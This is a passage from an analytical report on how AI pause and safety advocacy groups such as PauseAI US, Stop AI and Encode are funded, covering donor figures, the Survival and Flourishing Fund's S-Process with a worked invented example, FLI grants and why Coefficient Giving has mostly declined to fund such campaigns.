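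The GoFundMe page, the software appeal and all but the largest of the Manifund gifts come to less than $24,000. Small donors have given more than that, since this total leaves out Elmore's early supporters and the gifts made through Zeffy. Even so, occasional gifts of a few hundred dollars seem unlikely to support a staff of three.

Monthly gifts would suit salaries better. If 1,467 people each gave $25 a month, they would cover an annual budget of $440,000, and losing any one of them would make little difference. PauseAI US planned to set up continuous fundraising in the first half of 2025, but it has not published a figure for monthly income. PauseAI France has gone further with this model and has more than a hundred paying members. Building a membership takes staff time, and until late 2025 Elmore had done all of PauseAI US's fundraising herself. She invited anyone thinking of giving more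 than $1,000 to contact her directly. This is probably the best use of a lone fundraiser's time, but it tends to favour larger donors.

### PauseAI US from its 2024 tax return to late 2026

PauseAI US reported income of $288,000 and spending of $249,000 for 2024, according to Lucidodata, another site that compiles tax filings. That income probably included the Manifund money, since Manifund recorded its grant that year. If so, the appeal supplied 35% of the group's income, and without it PauseAI US would have spent $61,000 more than it took in.

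Colbourn's Bitcoin would then be 31% of the year's income. If Dickens's $30,000 also arrived before the end of December, the two donors together gave about 42%. Elmore told voters in the Donation Election that her group had "no big funders" and "it's all down to people like you". No large foundation supported the group, but few of her readers could have given $90,000, as Colbourn did.

By late 2025 the group had grown, and Elmore projected an annual budget of $440,000, in line with the previous year and about 50% more than the 2024 appeal had planned for. She wanted to raise $1 million in 2026, partly as a reserve and partly to hire beyond the staff of three. The $1 million would pay for about 27 months at the existing rate of spending, or less if she hired more people.

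When a commenter mentioned PauseAI US's "fundraising challenges", Elmore objected that it had many funders, including SFF and FLI, and was doing well for an organisation of its age whose leader had never raised money before. She thought its finances were probably more diverse and robust than those of most EA charities, which she said got all their money from Open Philanthropy or one other fund. The commenter withdrew the remark. PauseAI US has not published a breakdown of its 2025 income, so outsiders can't check how diverse its funding had become.

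The largest grant on public record is the $200,000 that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced in May 2026 for raising public awareness and building community engagement. That is 45% of PauseAI US's $440,000 budget, or about five and a half months of spending. If PauseAI US received the whole amount and otherwise raised only enough to meet its budget, it now depends more on FLI than it did on Colbourn in 2024.

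More money also allows more lobbying. Elmore wrote in 2024 that she was setting the charity up with the 501(h) election, which ties its lobbying limit to its spending. With qualifying spending of $440,000, the group could spend up to $88,000 a year on lobbying, of which at most $22,000 could go to grassroots lobbying. The Muster software costs $5,000 a year, which could use almost a quarter of the grassroots limit if volunteers used it only for calls about particular bills. Elmore also planned a 501(c)(4), the PauseAI US Action Fund, which would not face these limits.

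By 2026 PauseAI US was spending its money somewhat differently. The 2024 appeal had described two kinds of work, protests and lobbying. On Every.org, the charity now lists media work, volunteer groups and grassroots lobbying, and reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers and over 5,000 calls and emails. Volunteer-run local groups are cheap for a charity with three employees, although someone still has to recruit and train their leaders.

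It is not publicly known how much of the $1 million PauseAI US had raised by October 2026, or how much cash it held. The FLI grant alone would have covered its spending from mid-May until late October. Spending after that depends on gifts and grants that the group has not disclosed.

### Disputes over PauseAI US's conduct

Some of the people best placed to support PauseAI US object to how Elmore talks about them. In her 2025 post, she asked EA readers for money but also told them that they had "lost the plot", that many of them were complicit in the danger from AI, and that she no longer thought it worth her time to persuade them.

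Several readers replied that they were undecided or even sympathetic, and that Elmore was pushing them away. One suggested she check whether her existing donors had come from her angry posts or from her earlier, more substantive ones. Elmore answered that critics had no leverage in threatening to withdraw support they had never given. She wrote that people should join because they believe in the work, not because she had been nice to them. Another reader defended her tone as a good way to reach people who share EA's concerns but have tired of its manners and institutions.

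Either side could be right about the effect on donations, and the exchange contains no figures that would settle it. Elmore's question is fair for a movement that wants millions of supporters, since most of them will never read the EA Forum. But losing one or two large individual donors can hurt a group with a budget of $440,000, and the group's two largest known individual donors in 2024 both took part in discussions among people in or close to EA.

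In 2026 the argument spread to PauseAI Global. Its fundraising appeal, also posted on the discussion site LessWrong, described PauseAI US only as a distinct entity with a different leadership and approach. A commenter objected that nobody could assess the international organisation without knowing what the American one had done. A PauseAI staff member replied that the shared history wasn't central to the appeal and promised a fuller reply once colleagues had checked that the answer was accurate.

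PauseAI has also withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, according to the title of the LessWrong post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. A commenter there, who had argued with Elmore on the podcast *Doom Debates*, could see why her Twitter feed might look like a series of personal attacks on well-meaning people, and thought she relied too often on her own impression of someone's character. But he defended many of her moral judgements as reasoned, given how dangerous she believes building superintelligence is.

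There is no documented case of a donor stopping or reducing a gift over these controversies. FLI published its grant several months after Elmore's post, and less than a month after Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both groups were facing questions following an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. FLI may have decided earlier, so the timing is only weak evidence that the controversies did no damage. The disendorsement might do more damage, since some donors will have assumed that the two PauseAI organisations vouched for each other. A fall in income would appear in the tax return for 2026, which the group could file as late as November 2027.

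### Stop AI

Stop AI is often described as having almost no institutional money. This is plausible, but no published total of its income exists to confirm it.

Stop AI's methods limit who could fund it. The IRS ruled in 1975 that an organisation could not be tax-exempt as a charity or a social welfare group if its main activity was holding protests where it urged people to break the law. Foundations would therefore be wary of funding blockades, which leaves mainly individuals who don't want a tax deduction. Dickens, who was willing to fund protests, listed Stop AI among five organisations he would not support. He thought blocking traffic might turn the public against the cause, and that the founders kept changing their explanation of what it was for during an interview. Elmore says she expelled those founders from PauseAI because they wanted to do illegal and disruptive things, and she complains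 that people confuse the two groups because of their names. If people do confuse them, Stop AI's actions could also reduce donations to PauseAI US.

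## Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute

In 2023 Lightspeed Grants, whose largest funder was Jaan Tallinn, recommended $88,900 for Holly Elmore's campaign for a pause and $20,000 for PauseAI in the Netherlands. Elmore also raised $7,356 for her campaign on GoFundMe that year. Tallinn's money therefore reached the pause movement in its first year, when Elmore worked alone and PauseAI had not yet registered its foundation.

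Tallinn now gives mainly through SFF and leaves most grant decisions to evaluators. SFF's S-Process, in which the S stands for "simulation", uses software to simulate what would happen if he delegated his money to those evaluators in different proportions.

### From application to payment

Anyone who applies to SFF automatically requests a speculation grant, a fast grant from one of about 40 people SFF calls speculators. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses them, and some stay anonymous. By early 2025 they had about $20 million between them, up from an initial $4 million, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. If a speculator approves a request, the money usually arrives within a month.

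A speculation grant also qualifies an applicant for the main round. In 2026, applicants needed one by 6 May, two weeks after the deadline, to be sure of a place. An evaluator could still pick an application without one, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund says this is rare and that over 95% of applications in past rounds had a speculation grant. The grant itself may be small, as in 2024, when the Center for AI Policy, Encode and The Midas Project each got $10,000.

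SFF later raises or lowers each speculator's budget according to the value the S-Process assigns to their grants, so speculators have a reason to back groups they expect the evaluators to favor. PauseAI US received speculation grants but apparently nothing from the main round in 2024, which may have made speculators more cautious about supporting it again.

In the main round, each evaluator states how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do. The first $50,000 might keep a small group open and the next $50,000 might pay for a new employee, but a fifth $50,000 might do very little. The evaluators discuss the applicants and revise their numbers until the last meeting. The software then cycles through the evaluators, each time giving a little money to the applicant for which that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good.

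Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has taken part in four SFF rounds, thinks the system works well enough for evaluators to state their honest views. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he concedes that an evaluator could game it somewhat but says the others would notice.

Tallinn also enters numbers for how much he values letting each evaluator direct more money. He can change the amounts at the end and make grants the process did not endorse. Before SFF's late 2023 round ended, he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at MIT. The group's recommended grant in the round itself was $223,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023).

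SFF evaluators can't investigate every applicant properly. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, writes that he worked well beyond the required hours in two rounds and still had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. SFF requires evaluators only to skim each application that has a speculation grant. This limited review probably hurts a young campaign group more than a laboratory with published papers, unless one of the evaluators already knows the group.

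Tallinn pays each grant to a "receiving charity", which may be the applicant or its fiscal sponsor. SFF named the March On Foundation as the receiving charity for Encode's 2024 grant and Encode's own corporation for its 2025 grant. Some recommendations never become grants because the payment proves too complicated. A grant round takes six to eight months.

### An invented example with $300,000

In this invented example, a donor has $300,000 to give and trusts two evaluators, Ada and Ben, equally. A protest group, a lobbying group and a research laboratory apply. The table shows how much Ada and Ben value each successive $50,000 given to each applicant. Neither thinks the laboratory could use more than $200,000.

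| Evaluator and applicant | First $50,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: protest group | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Ada: lobbying group | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ada: laboratory | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben: protest group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: lobbying group | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben: laboratory | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Each evaluator gets three turns, and each turn moves $50,000:

1. Ada funds the protest group, which she values at 10.
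2. Ben funds the laboratory, which he also values at 10.
3. Ada compares another $50,000 for the protest group (7) with another $50,000 for the laboratory (8), and picks the laboratory.
4. Ben gives the laboratory its third $50,000 (8).
5. Ada now values more money for the laboratory at only 4, so she returns to the protest group (7).
6. Ben gives the laboratory its fourth $50,000 (7) because he values the lobbying group slightly less (6).

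The laboratory ends up with $200,000 and the protest group with $100,000. Ben thinks the protest group is worthless but can't stop Ada from funding it. The lobbying group gets nothing, even though both evaluators quite like it and value its first $50,000 at 5.5 on average, compared with 5 for the protest group's. SFF intends results like this, because it would rather fund what one evaluator is excited about than what all of them find acceptable.

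The grants also depend on how much the donor trusts each evaluator. If he gave Ada's third turn to Ben, Ben would use it to bring the laboratory's total to $200,000 and would then spend his last turn on the lobbying group. The protest group and the lobbying group would get $50,000 each.

A speculation grant counts towards the final amount. If the protest group had already received $20,000 from a speculator, it would get the other $80,000 after the round. If the lobbying group had received $20,000, it would keep that and get nothing more.

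In 2024 and 2025 SFF also added a simulated evaluator, which uses the average of all the evaluators' numbers. This helps applicants such as the lobbying group, which many evaluators like but none strongly favors. But the simulated evaluator accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in 2025.

### Main, Freedom and Fairness

Since 2024 SFF has divided its evaluators into three tracks. In 2025 six worked on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. Freedom Track evaluators look for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority in governments or companies, and Fairness Track evaluators look for ways to help people with little power. Applicants can flag their work for either theme, but evaluators on every track may fund any eligible application. The final amount is the sum of what the three tracks and the simulated evaluator recommend.

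Almost all of Encode's 2025 grant came from the Freedom Track, which recommended $504,000, up from $21,000 the year before. The Main Track recommended $12,000 and the Fairness Track nothing. At least one of the three Freedom evaluators must have strongly favored the group.

Encode also benefited because the Freedom Track recommended $13.99 million in grants, rather than the $2 million to $4 million SFF had expected. If Tallinn had held the track to $4 million and cut every grant in proportion, Encode would have received about $144,000 from it. SFF has again estimated $2 million to $4 million for the track in 2026, so Encode can't safely budget for another grant of the same size.

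### Matching pledges

Since 2025, a group has been able to take some or all of its SFF money as a matching pledge. The group chooses the deadline and the matching rate, from 0.25x to 4x. At 1x, Tallinn adds a dollar for every dollar the group raises elsewhere, up to the amount of the pledge.

If Tallinn pledges $100,000 at 1x and the group raises $60,000 from other donors in time, he gives it another $60,000, for a total of $120,000. With an ordinary $100,000 grant, the group would have had $160,000, so it loses the remaining $40,000 of the pledge. The pledge pays out in full only if the group raises at least $100,000.

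A group might still prefer the pledge because some donors give more when someone doubles their gift. SFF's software also gives more favourable treatment to applicants who accept pledges, because it counts the outside money they would have to raise. A group may therefore be choosing between a smaller certain grant and a larger uncertain pledge.

The group has to find donors itself and may fail, so it can't treat the pledge as cash when deciding whether to hire someone. The deadline may also force its director to spend weeks fundraising at a bad time for the campaign. A group that already has a mailing list and a fundraiser will find this much easier than one whose founder raises all the money herself, as Elmore did until late 2025. SFF says it wants pledges to make its grantees more independent and bring in other donors. For a group with few supporters, the immediate effect could be the opposite,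 because if its appeal fails, it loses the match as well.

None of the groups in this debate received a matching pledge from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025, but they had to compete for donations with groups that did. SFF lists 29 pledges worth $8.83 million, and at the chosen matching rates the recipients would have to raise about $15.4 million elsewhere to claim them all. The largest pledge, $1.392 million matched 1:1, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that also wants an international halt to the race to superintelligence. Donors who supported a halt could have their gifts to MIRI doubled until 31 December 2025, up to the pledge limit, while PauseAI US had no SFF match to offer in its winter appeal.

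### What the groups received

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $19.86 million from its 2024 round, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Of this, $19.01 million was in recommendations, and the rest was in speculation grants that exceeded the recommended amounts. SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025, which was more than in 2024 but less than in 2023, when its two rounds, including Lightspeed, came to about $42 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Groups that started in 2023 and first applied in 2024 therefore applied in the year with the least funding of the three.

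The table shows the grants to the seven groups in SFF's lists from late 2023 to 2025, and the grant to PauseAI US that FLI published in 2026.

| Programme | Group | Amount recommended | Speculation grant included | Matching pledge included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed, 2023 | Elmore, before she founded PauseAI US | $88,900 | none | none |
| Lightspeed, 2023 | PauseAI | $20,000 | none | none |
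| SFF, 2024 | Center for AI Policy | $288,000 | $10,000 | none |
| SFF, 2024 | Encode | $50,000 | $10,000 | none |
| SFF, 2024 | The Midas Project | $31,000 | $10,000 | none |
| SFF, 2025 | Encode | $516,000 | $234,000 | none |
| FLI, published May 2026 | PauseAI US | $200,000 | not applicable | none |

The two S-Process rounds in the table recommended $885,000 for these groups, about 1.7% of the rounds' combined total. Encode accounts for almost two thirds of the $885,000. ControlAI and Stop AI do not appear in any of the lists, and neither PauseAI organisation appears in 2024 or 2025.

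A group's absence from the lists is good evidence that it got nothing from the main round, but Tallinn may still have funded it through a speculation grant. In the 2024 list, seven organisations had speculation grants larger than their final recommendations, and the differences add up to $847,000, which accounts for all of the $0.85 million that SFF reports as extra spending. The 2025 figures match in the same way. SFF's totals therefore seem to leave out speculation grants to applicants for whom the round recommended nothing, which would explain why those to PauseAI US are missing from the 2024 list.

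Despite the small share, SFF's evaluators don't necessarily oppose a halt. In 2025 they recommended $1.607 million for MIRI, about three times as much as for Encode. Two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were Main Track evaluators that year, but the Main Track supplied only $46,000 of the recommended amount. The Freedom Track supplied the rest, which suggests that the two did not decide the grant to their own organisation. MIRI had worked on AI risk for more than twenty years, so many evaluators would have known it better than they knew young protest groups.

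SFF planned to announce its main 2026 results in September and pay the grants by the end of the year. There was no sign of a published list by early October, so it isn't known whether any of these groups will get money from the round. SFF's headline estimate of $20 million to $40 million includes $6 million to $12 million for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. That leaves $14 million to $28 million for the three main tracks, where the campaigners compete.

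### Whether SFF will fund a 501(c)(4)

SFF's policy on 501(c)(4) groups matters to any organisation that mainly lobbies. SFF's public announcements include no 2025 notice limiting grants to these groups, but the list is incomplete and omits even that year's results. The grants are better evidence. In 2024 SFF recommended $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy and $1.62 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, both 501(c)(4) groups. In 2025 it recommended another $772,000 for the Action Fund. If SFF introduced a limit that year, the limit either allowed exceptions or came too late to affect the round.

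The 2026 rules look stricter because they require a nonprofit to have "charity status" or a sponsor that has it. Read literally, this excludes a 501(c)(4) without a charitable sponsor, and lobbying through a sponsor would count against the sponsor's own limit. SFF may use "charity status" more loosely than American tax lawyers do, or it may have another way to pay. In 2023, part of the Action Fund's money was to come through a sister company, now called Survival and Flourishing Corp. The list of 2026 grants should help settle this, since a grant to an unsponsored 501(c)(4) would show that SFF does not apply the rule literally.

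### Lightspeed Grants and its successor

Lightspeed Grants ran alongside SFF's late 2023 round, with different evaluators but a similar pool of applicants. It aimed to answer applicants within about 60 days. Those who couldn't wait could ask for a "venture grant", which SFF's speculators could pay straight away from their existing budgets, as *Launching Lightspeed Grants* explains. Lightspeed later raised or lowered those budgets based on how well the grants turned out.

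Lightspeed set its grant amounts first, and SFF's evaluators took them into account so that nobody received too much by applying to both. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in total, and SFF's own evaluators recommended $9.16 million.

Elmore's grant came in two parts, $69,900 and then $19,000, and PauseAI received its full $20,000 with the first. Lightspeed also recommended $30,000 for a project listed as "Colbourn AGI Moratorium", presumably the work of Greg Colbourn, who gave PauseAI US a Bitcoin the following year. The three grants for a pause or moratorium come to $138,900, a small sum for Tallinn and 1.4% of Lightspeed's total.

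Lightspeed could also help people SFF would have turned away. SFF requires an individual to find a fiscal sponsor before applying, and in 2023 Elmore was still looking for one.

A similar new programme, Lightcone Commons, uses the S-Process and takes applications from individuals as well as organisations. It is open to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 in the year. Donors can follow evaluators they trust or choose organisations themselves. Mowshowitz expected the first round to distribute about $20 million, with recommendations by roughly 23 October 2026.

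The new platform could help the campaigners more than another SFF round of the same size. In SFF's 2024 and 2025 rounds, an applicant had to appeal to evaluators whom one donor had agreed to trust. On the new platform, a single donor who favours protests could bring in an evaluator who shares that view. But some evaluators will be familiar, since Mowshowitz is taking part in the first round.

### How FLI chooses its grantees

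FLI chose some of its grantees through the S-Process in 2023, when it joined Tallinn as a funder of the late round. Like Tallinn, it could decide which evaluators to trust and adjust the amounts at the end. It supported four organisations:

- the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank ($769,000)
- The Future Society, which works on AI governance ($365,000)
- the Oxford China Policy Lab ($252,000)
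- AI Impacts, a research group ($162,000)

These grants add up to $1.548 million, about 16% of what FLI spent on grantmaking that year. None of the four recipients was a protest group or a strict-regulation group. In 2024 and 2025 Tallinn was the only funder of SFF's main round.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) later made a grant to PauseAI US that was more supportive of a pause. The money is meant to promote the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." This is almost exactly what the PauseAI groups demand, and it is general enough not to use up a charity's lobbying allowance. FLI's published entry lists the amount, the purpose and Elmore's name, but gives no reasons for the choice.

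The date of the grant is also uncertain. Elmore named FLI as one of her funders in the discussion below her 2025 post, but FLI didn't publish the $200,000 grant until May 2026. Either FLI had made an earlier grant, or it published this one months after agreeing to it. If it published this one late, PauseAI US may have spent part of the money by then, and the grant would be a poor guide to how long the group could keep going after May. PauseAI Global also relies on FLI.

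Unlike SFF, FLI also runs its own campaigns. It can work with a grantee as a partner, as it did with Encode and ControlAI against deepfakes. That may help a group whose plans fit FLI's, but a group that wants to criticise FLI's strategy in public has more to lose.

### Tallinn's place in both funders

Tallinn helped found FLI and has given it money, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026), and he still sits on its board. In 2023 he also gave $1 million to MIT, where Tegmark, FLI's president, is a professor. These ties add to the risk that a group which fell out with Tallinn would lose funding from both SFF and FLI.

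The two funders still make different decisions, as they did with PauseAI US. Their money also comes from different people, since Vitalik Buterin supplied much of FLI's. If Tallinn lost his fortune, SFF would be hurt immediately and FLI probably much less. A group planning its budget might reasonably count them as two sources but prepare for losing both at once.

A separate concern is that a pause would presumably reduce the value of Tallinn's shares in Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He was an early investor in Anthropic and in DeepMind, which is now part of Google. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026), Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and is one of SFF's Main Track evaluators for 2026, calls Tallinn one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

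Tallinn's grants give little sign that he favours mild campaigns that leave Anthropic alone, though a critic might expect him to. Lightspeed used his money to support campaigns for a moratorium in 2023, and SFF used it to support MIRI in 2025. The speed limits and off-switches he favours would restrict Anthropic as much as its rivals. A grantee that went easy on Anthropic without being asked would be harder to detect.

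Shapira points out that some of the wealth from Anthropic's growth goes through Tallinn to efforts to reduce the risk from AI. To the extent that SFF depends on this money, the campaigners' funding grows with the industry they want to restrain. But Tallinn also made money from Skype and cryptocurrency, so it isn't clear how much SFF depends on Anthropic.

Anthropic's stock market listing should make it easier for Tallinn to turn his shares into grants, and it could also create new donors. The company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, though they seem unlikely to spend much of it on campaigns to pause their own company's work. If governments agreed to a pause, campaigners would still need money to defend it, while Tallinn, one of their main supporters, would be getting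 poorer.

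## Why larger funders declined, and the replies

SFF and FLI matter so much to the campaigners partly because Coefficient Giving, which could pay for all of them many times over, has mostly not funded them. The evidence about its reasons comes from its published criteria, its grants, remarks by people close to it, and the accounts of people it did not fund. Those accounts need the most care, since unsuccessful applicants often have to guess why they were turned down.

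### What Coefficient Giving has said

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited work in six areas: technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. It neither invited nor excluded lobbying and pause campaigns. A group working out the terms of a treaty could have applied under international governance. But most of the request is about developing and vetting proposals, and little of it covers getting legislators to pass them.

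Some of Coefficient Giving's criteria would be hard for a young campaign group to meet. It usually wanted to start with a grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year and preferred to leave smaller grants to other funders. For unrestricted support, it looked for a solid track record and an "appropriate runway". It also discouraged proposals for new organisations with several broad aims. In November 2024, PauseAI US had enough money for about six weeks and was asking for $150,000, so it would have struggled to meet most of these criteria even if the evaluator had approved of protests.

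Coefficient Giving runs another programme that pays for training, events and publications about AI risk, but says the programme is not primarily for direct work in the field. That description fits a course for future policy staff better than a lobbyist's salary.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), gave his personal view in the 2023 essay *We're Not Ready*. He guessed that a pause would be bad if it relied on executive orders that the next administration would probably overturn, had patchy enforcement and did nothing about progress in hardware and algorithms. He had no settled view on whether to advocate for any particular policy, and he worried that people might mistake his silence for opposition to outcomes he supported. People could misread Coefficient's lack of grants to pause groups in the same way.

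### What applicants and critics have said

Elmore told voters in the 2024 Donation Election that Open Philanthropy would not fund PauseAI US "for political reasons". She didn't explain the phrase, which could mean that the funder feared controversy, thought protests were bad politics, or disagreed with the demand for a pause. She also didn't say whether the funder had told her this or she had inferred it.

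Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, believes that Dustin Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. He thinks this narrowed what Open Philanthropy could fund (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*).

Moskovitz has partly confirmed that the non-financial burdens of grants matter to him. In an online discussion of causes that Good Ventures preferred not to fund, he wrote that such grants burden the wider movement as well as him and his wife. He disliked calling these burdens "PR" because they include the effort of making decisions and defending them to others. He said he was in favour of other people funding the same work. The discussion was about causes such as the possible sentience of AI systems, so it shows how he thinks about controversial grants in general but doesn't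 prove that he vetoed any to pause campaigns.

### The policy advocacy it did fund

Coefficient does fund some lobbying. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a recommended grant of $3 million over two years to the group (ARI), which it describes as an advocacy organisation. ARI covers present harms from AI as well as catastrophic risks, and Tristan Williams, the former Center for AI Policy researcher, says it has the largest team in Washington working on the issue. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* records another $3 million over two years for what appears to be ARI's charitable partner. The two grants total almost seven times what SFF's 2024 and 2025 rounds recommended for the seven campaign groups.

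Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a page of compiled tax data, lists a payment of $2,948,728 to ARI in 2025. This may be the recommended grant being paid out, so adding the two figures could double-count the money. The page also lists $6.4 million for the Accountable Justice Action Fund, which apparently works on criminal justice, a contentious subject in American politics. If the data are right, the funder has a legal entity for paying lobbying groups and is willing to use it.

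Open Philanthropy also gave the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, $552,500 for AI safety research and advocacy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy*. It then ended the relationship with a final $423,500 grant in July 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* (2024). The timing fits Habryka's theory, but funders drop grantees for many reasons, and the grant record doesn't include a reason for this decision.

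Coefficient does fund advocacy, and has given generously to a broad policy group with experienced staff. The campaigners' problem is that groups demanding a halt or a licensing system have received little or no publicly disclosed funding from it.

In 2026 Coefficient reorganised its AI governance work. When it closed its request for proposals, it said it expected to give more to AI governance that year but would spend more staff time looking for important gaps itself. In July it hired Caleb Watney to run its American AI policy grants (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that advocates faster scientific and technological progress, and also oversees Coefficient's fund for economic growth. Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run the American portfolio, kept responsibility for international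 policy.

An American group such as PauseAI US or Encode would now presumably deal with Watney's team, while Muehlhauser's would handle PauseAI Global's treaty. Watney's background makes him unlikely to fund a campaign for a halt. But he says that many of the institutions AI policy needs don't exist yet and that philanthropy should help build them, so he may be open to funding new advocacy groups.

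### How much AI safety money goes to advocacy

Williams tried to estimate advocacy's share of all AI safety funding in 2025. He concluded from public grant lists that less than 2% went to direct advocacy, roughly the lobbying that 501(c)(4) groups do. He thought the true figure was almost certainly higher, because funders may keep political grants private and the lists leave out individual donors. His 90% range was 1% to 15%. Someone familiar with AI safety funding gave him a best guess of 2.5%, which he applied to assumed total spending of $800 million a year to get about $20 million for advocacy.

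He also thought the total could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion, and the answer changes greatly with both numbers:

| Advocacy's share | Total of $400 million | Total of $800 million | Total of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 million | $8 million | $20 million |
| 2.5% | $10 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| 15% | $60 million | $120 million | $300 million |

The most extreme values in the table are unlikely, but even the middle column ranges from $8 million to $120 million. The $800 million figure may be too high for philanthropy alone. The 2025 amounts for Coefficient, Longview, SFF, Macroscopic and FLI add up to about $550 million, although they mix commitments, recommendations and expenses. At 2.5%, that would be about $14 million for advocacy.

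The share in published grants is indeed low. ARI's grant averages $1.5 million a year, or 0.9% of the $168 million Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. Adding the grant to ARI's apparent partner raises this to 1.8%, but including policy grants in the total would lower it again. SFF gave advocacy a larger share. If Encode counts as a 501(c)(4), as Williams assumes, 501(c)(4) groups received about 10% of SFF's 2024 round and just under 4% of its 2025 round. But Coefficient is so much larger that its share largely determines the average.

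For the same reason, Coefficient's unpublished grants are the biggest source of error. In a field that spends $800 million, every $8 million of unpublished advocacy grants adds one percentage point to advocacy's share. The definition of advocacy matters almost as much. Counting the $5.8 million FLI spent on marketing and communications in 2025 would add 0.7 points. Williams's definition may also leave out much of the protest groups' money, because most of them are charities.

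Advocacy's small share of funding may be appropriate, since a few million dollars pays for a lot of meetings in Washington, while technical research needs many salaries and expensive computing. Campaigners have more reason to worry about Leading the Future, a political fund backed by tech investors and AI firms, which had raised more than $100 million by late 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. That is about five times Williams's best guess for annual advocacy spending.

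### The case against funding advocacy

After talking to people who knew the funders, Williams concluded that most were open to advocacy but set a standard that few groups could meet. He had first assumed that they opposed it. Some funders do exclude it. Founders Pledge, which directs entrepreneurs' donations, does not fund any 501(c)(4) work. Williams accepts that advocacy should meet a higher standard than research, because bad advocacy can do damage while bad research usually wastes only money.

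The harm people mention most is partisanship. If voters come to see AI safety as one party's cause, the other party will oppose it, and any law may depend on who won the last election. Coefficient Giving describes itself as nonpartisan and AI governance as a bipartisan issue, so it has reason to avoid a group that might make the issue partisan. Williams replies that AI was entering politics anyway, and that the Center for AI Policy reduced the risk by courting both parties. The industry's $100 million political fund supports his first point. But a fight between AI companies and their critics need not divide Democrats from Republicans, and a badly run campaign could still cause that division. The objection applies less to a group that briefs both parties in private than to one whose protests attract mostly one side.

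Another worry is that a flawed law could last for decades. On average, Congress repeals a law in full less than once in each two-year term. The Center's director saw this as a reason to lobby Congress, since a law passed now would still be in force when much more dangerous systems arrive. Williams suggests giving such laws an expiry date or requiring Congress to renew them. That would limit the harm from a bad law, but a good one could then lapse at the worst time, when the industry is richer and has more lobbyists. Karnofsky had the opposite worry about executive orders, that a pause would be too easy to undo. The two worries are compatible, since a law could last too long while its enforcement collapses, but a funder who holds both will find few proposals acceptable.

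Some funders think weak advocates "take up too much oxygen". According to the Center's director, an average congressional staffer may have only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that time is fixed, one bad half-hour meeting uses all of it, and the next group can't get a meeting. Williams expects a good meeting to increase the time available. He gives the example of Representative Bill Foster, who spoke at the Center's demonstration of AI risks and has since attended other AI safety events. This is weak evidence, because Foster is only one congressman and, as a physicist, might have attended anyway. Other safety groups could probably get better evidence by asking offices that met the Center whether they became more or less willing to meet such groups afterward.

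Funders also find it hard to tell whether advocacy works. Williams admits that nobody knows what the Center's impact was, though three congressional offices accepted its edits to their bills. Much lobbying has to stay private, and a legislator who changes position rarely credits a lobbyist. Williams thinks grantmakers favour research because it produces something they can read. He also counts four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts on the major funders' staffs, and thinks these staff lean towards the kind of work they know.

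He has a point, but a published paper is also poor evidence that the world is safer. A grantmaker who accepts papers as a sign of progress in research could accept changes to draft bills as a sign of progress in lobbying. Protest groups would do worse by this measure, because their results are further removed from any text.

Press coverage is a different problem because it harms the donor. A government-relations specialist who had met the Center's director wrote that an effective effort to tie AI safety groups to their funders, with coverage in *Politico*, had made it riskier for prominent donors to fund federal policy work. The specialist didn't know whether this had influenced any of the Center's funders. Another commenter thought the risk was a poor reason to withdraw, arguing that groups that keep quiet to gain access are ignored when they finally say what they mean.

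Moskovitz has more reason to worry about this than most donors. Because he pays for so much of the field, an attack on one of his grants can discredit researchers who had nothing to do with it. An individual who gives $10,000 poses no such risk, so it makes some sense to leave controversial groups to other donors, as Moskovitz says he wants. But those donors then have to supply the money, and judging by the sums in the table, too few do.

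### The Midas Project and the OpenAI subpoenas

The legal risk of adversarial campaigns was mostly hypothetical until 2025, though funders had already raised it with The Midas Project, a watchdog group.

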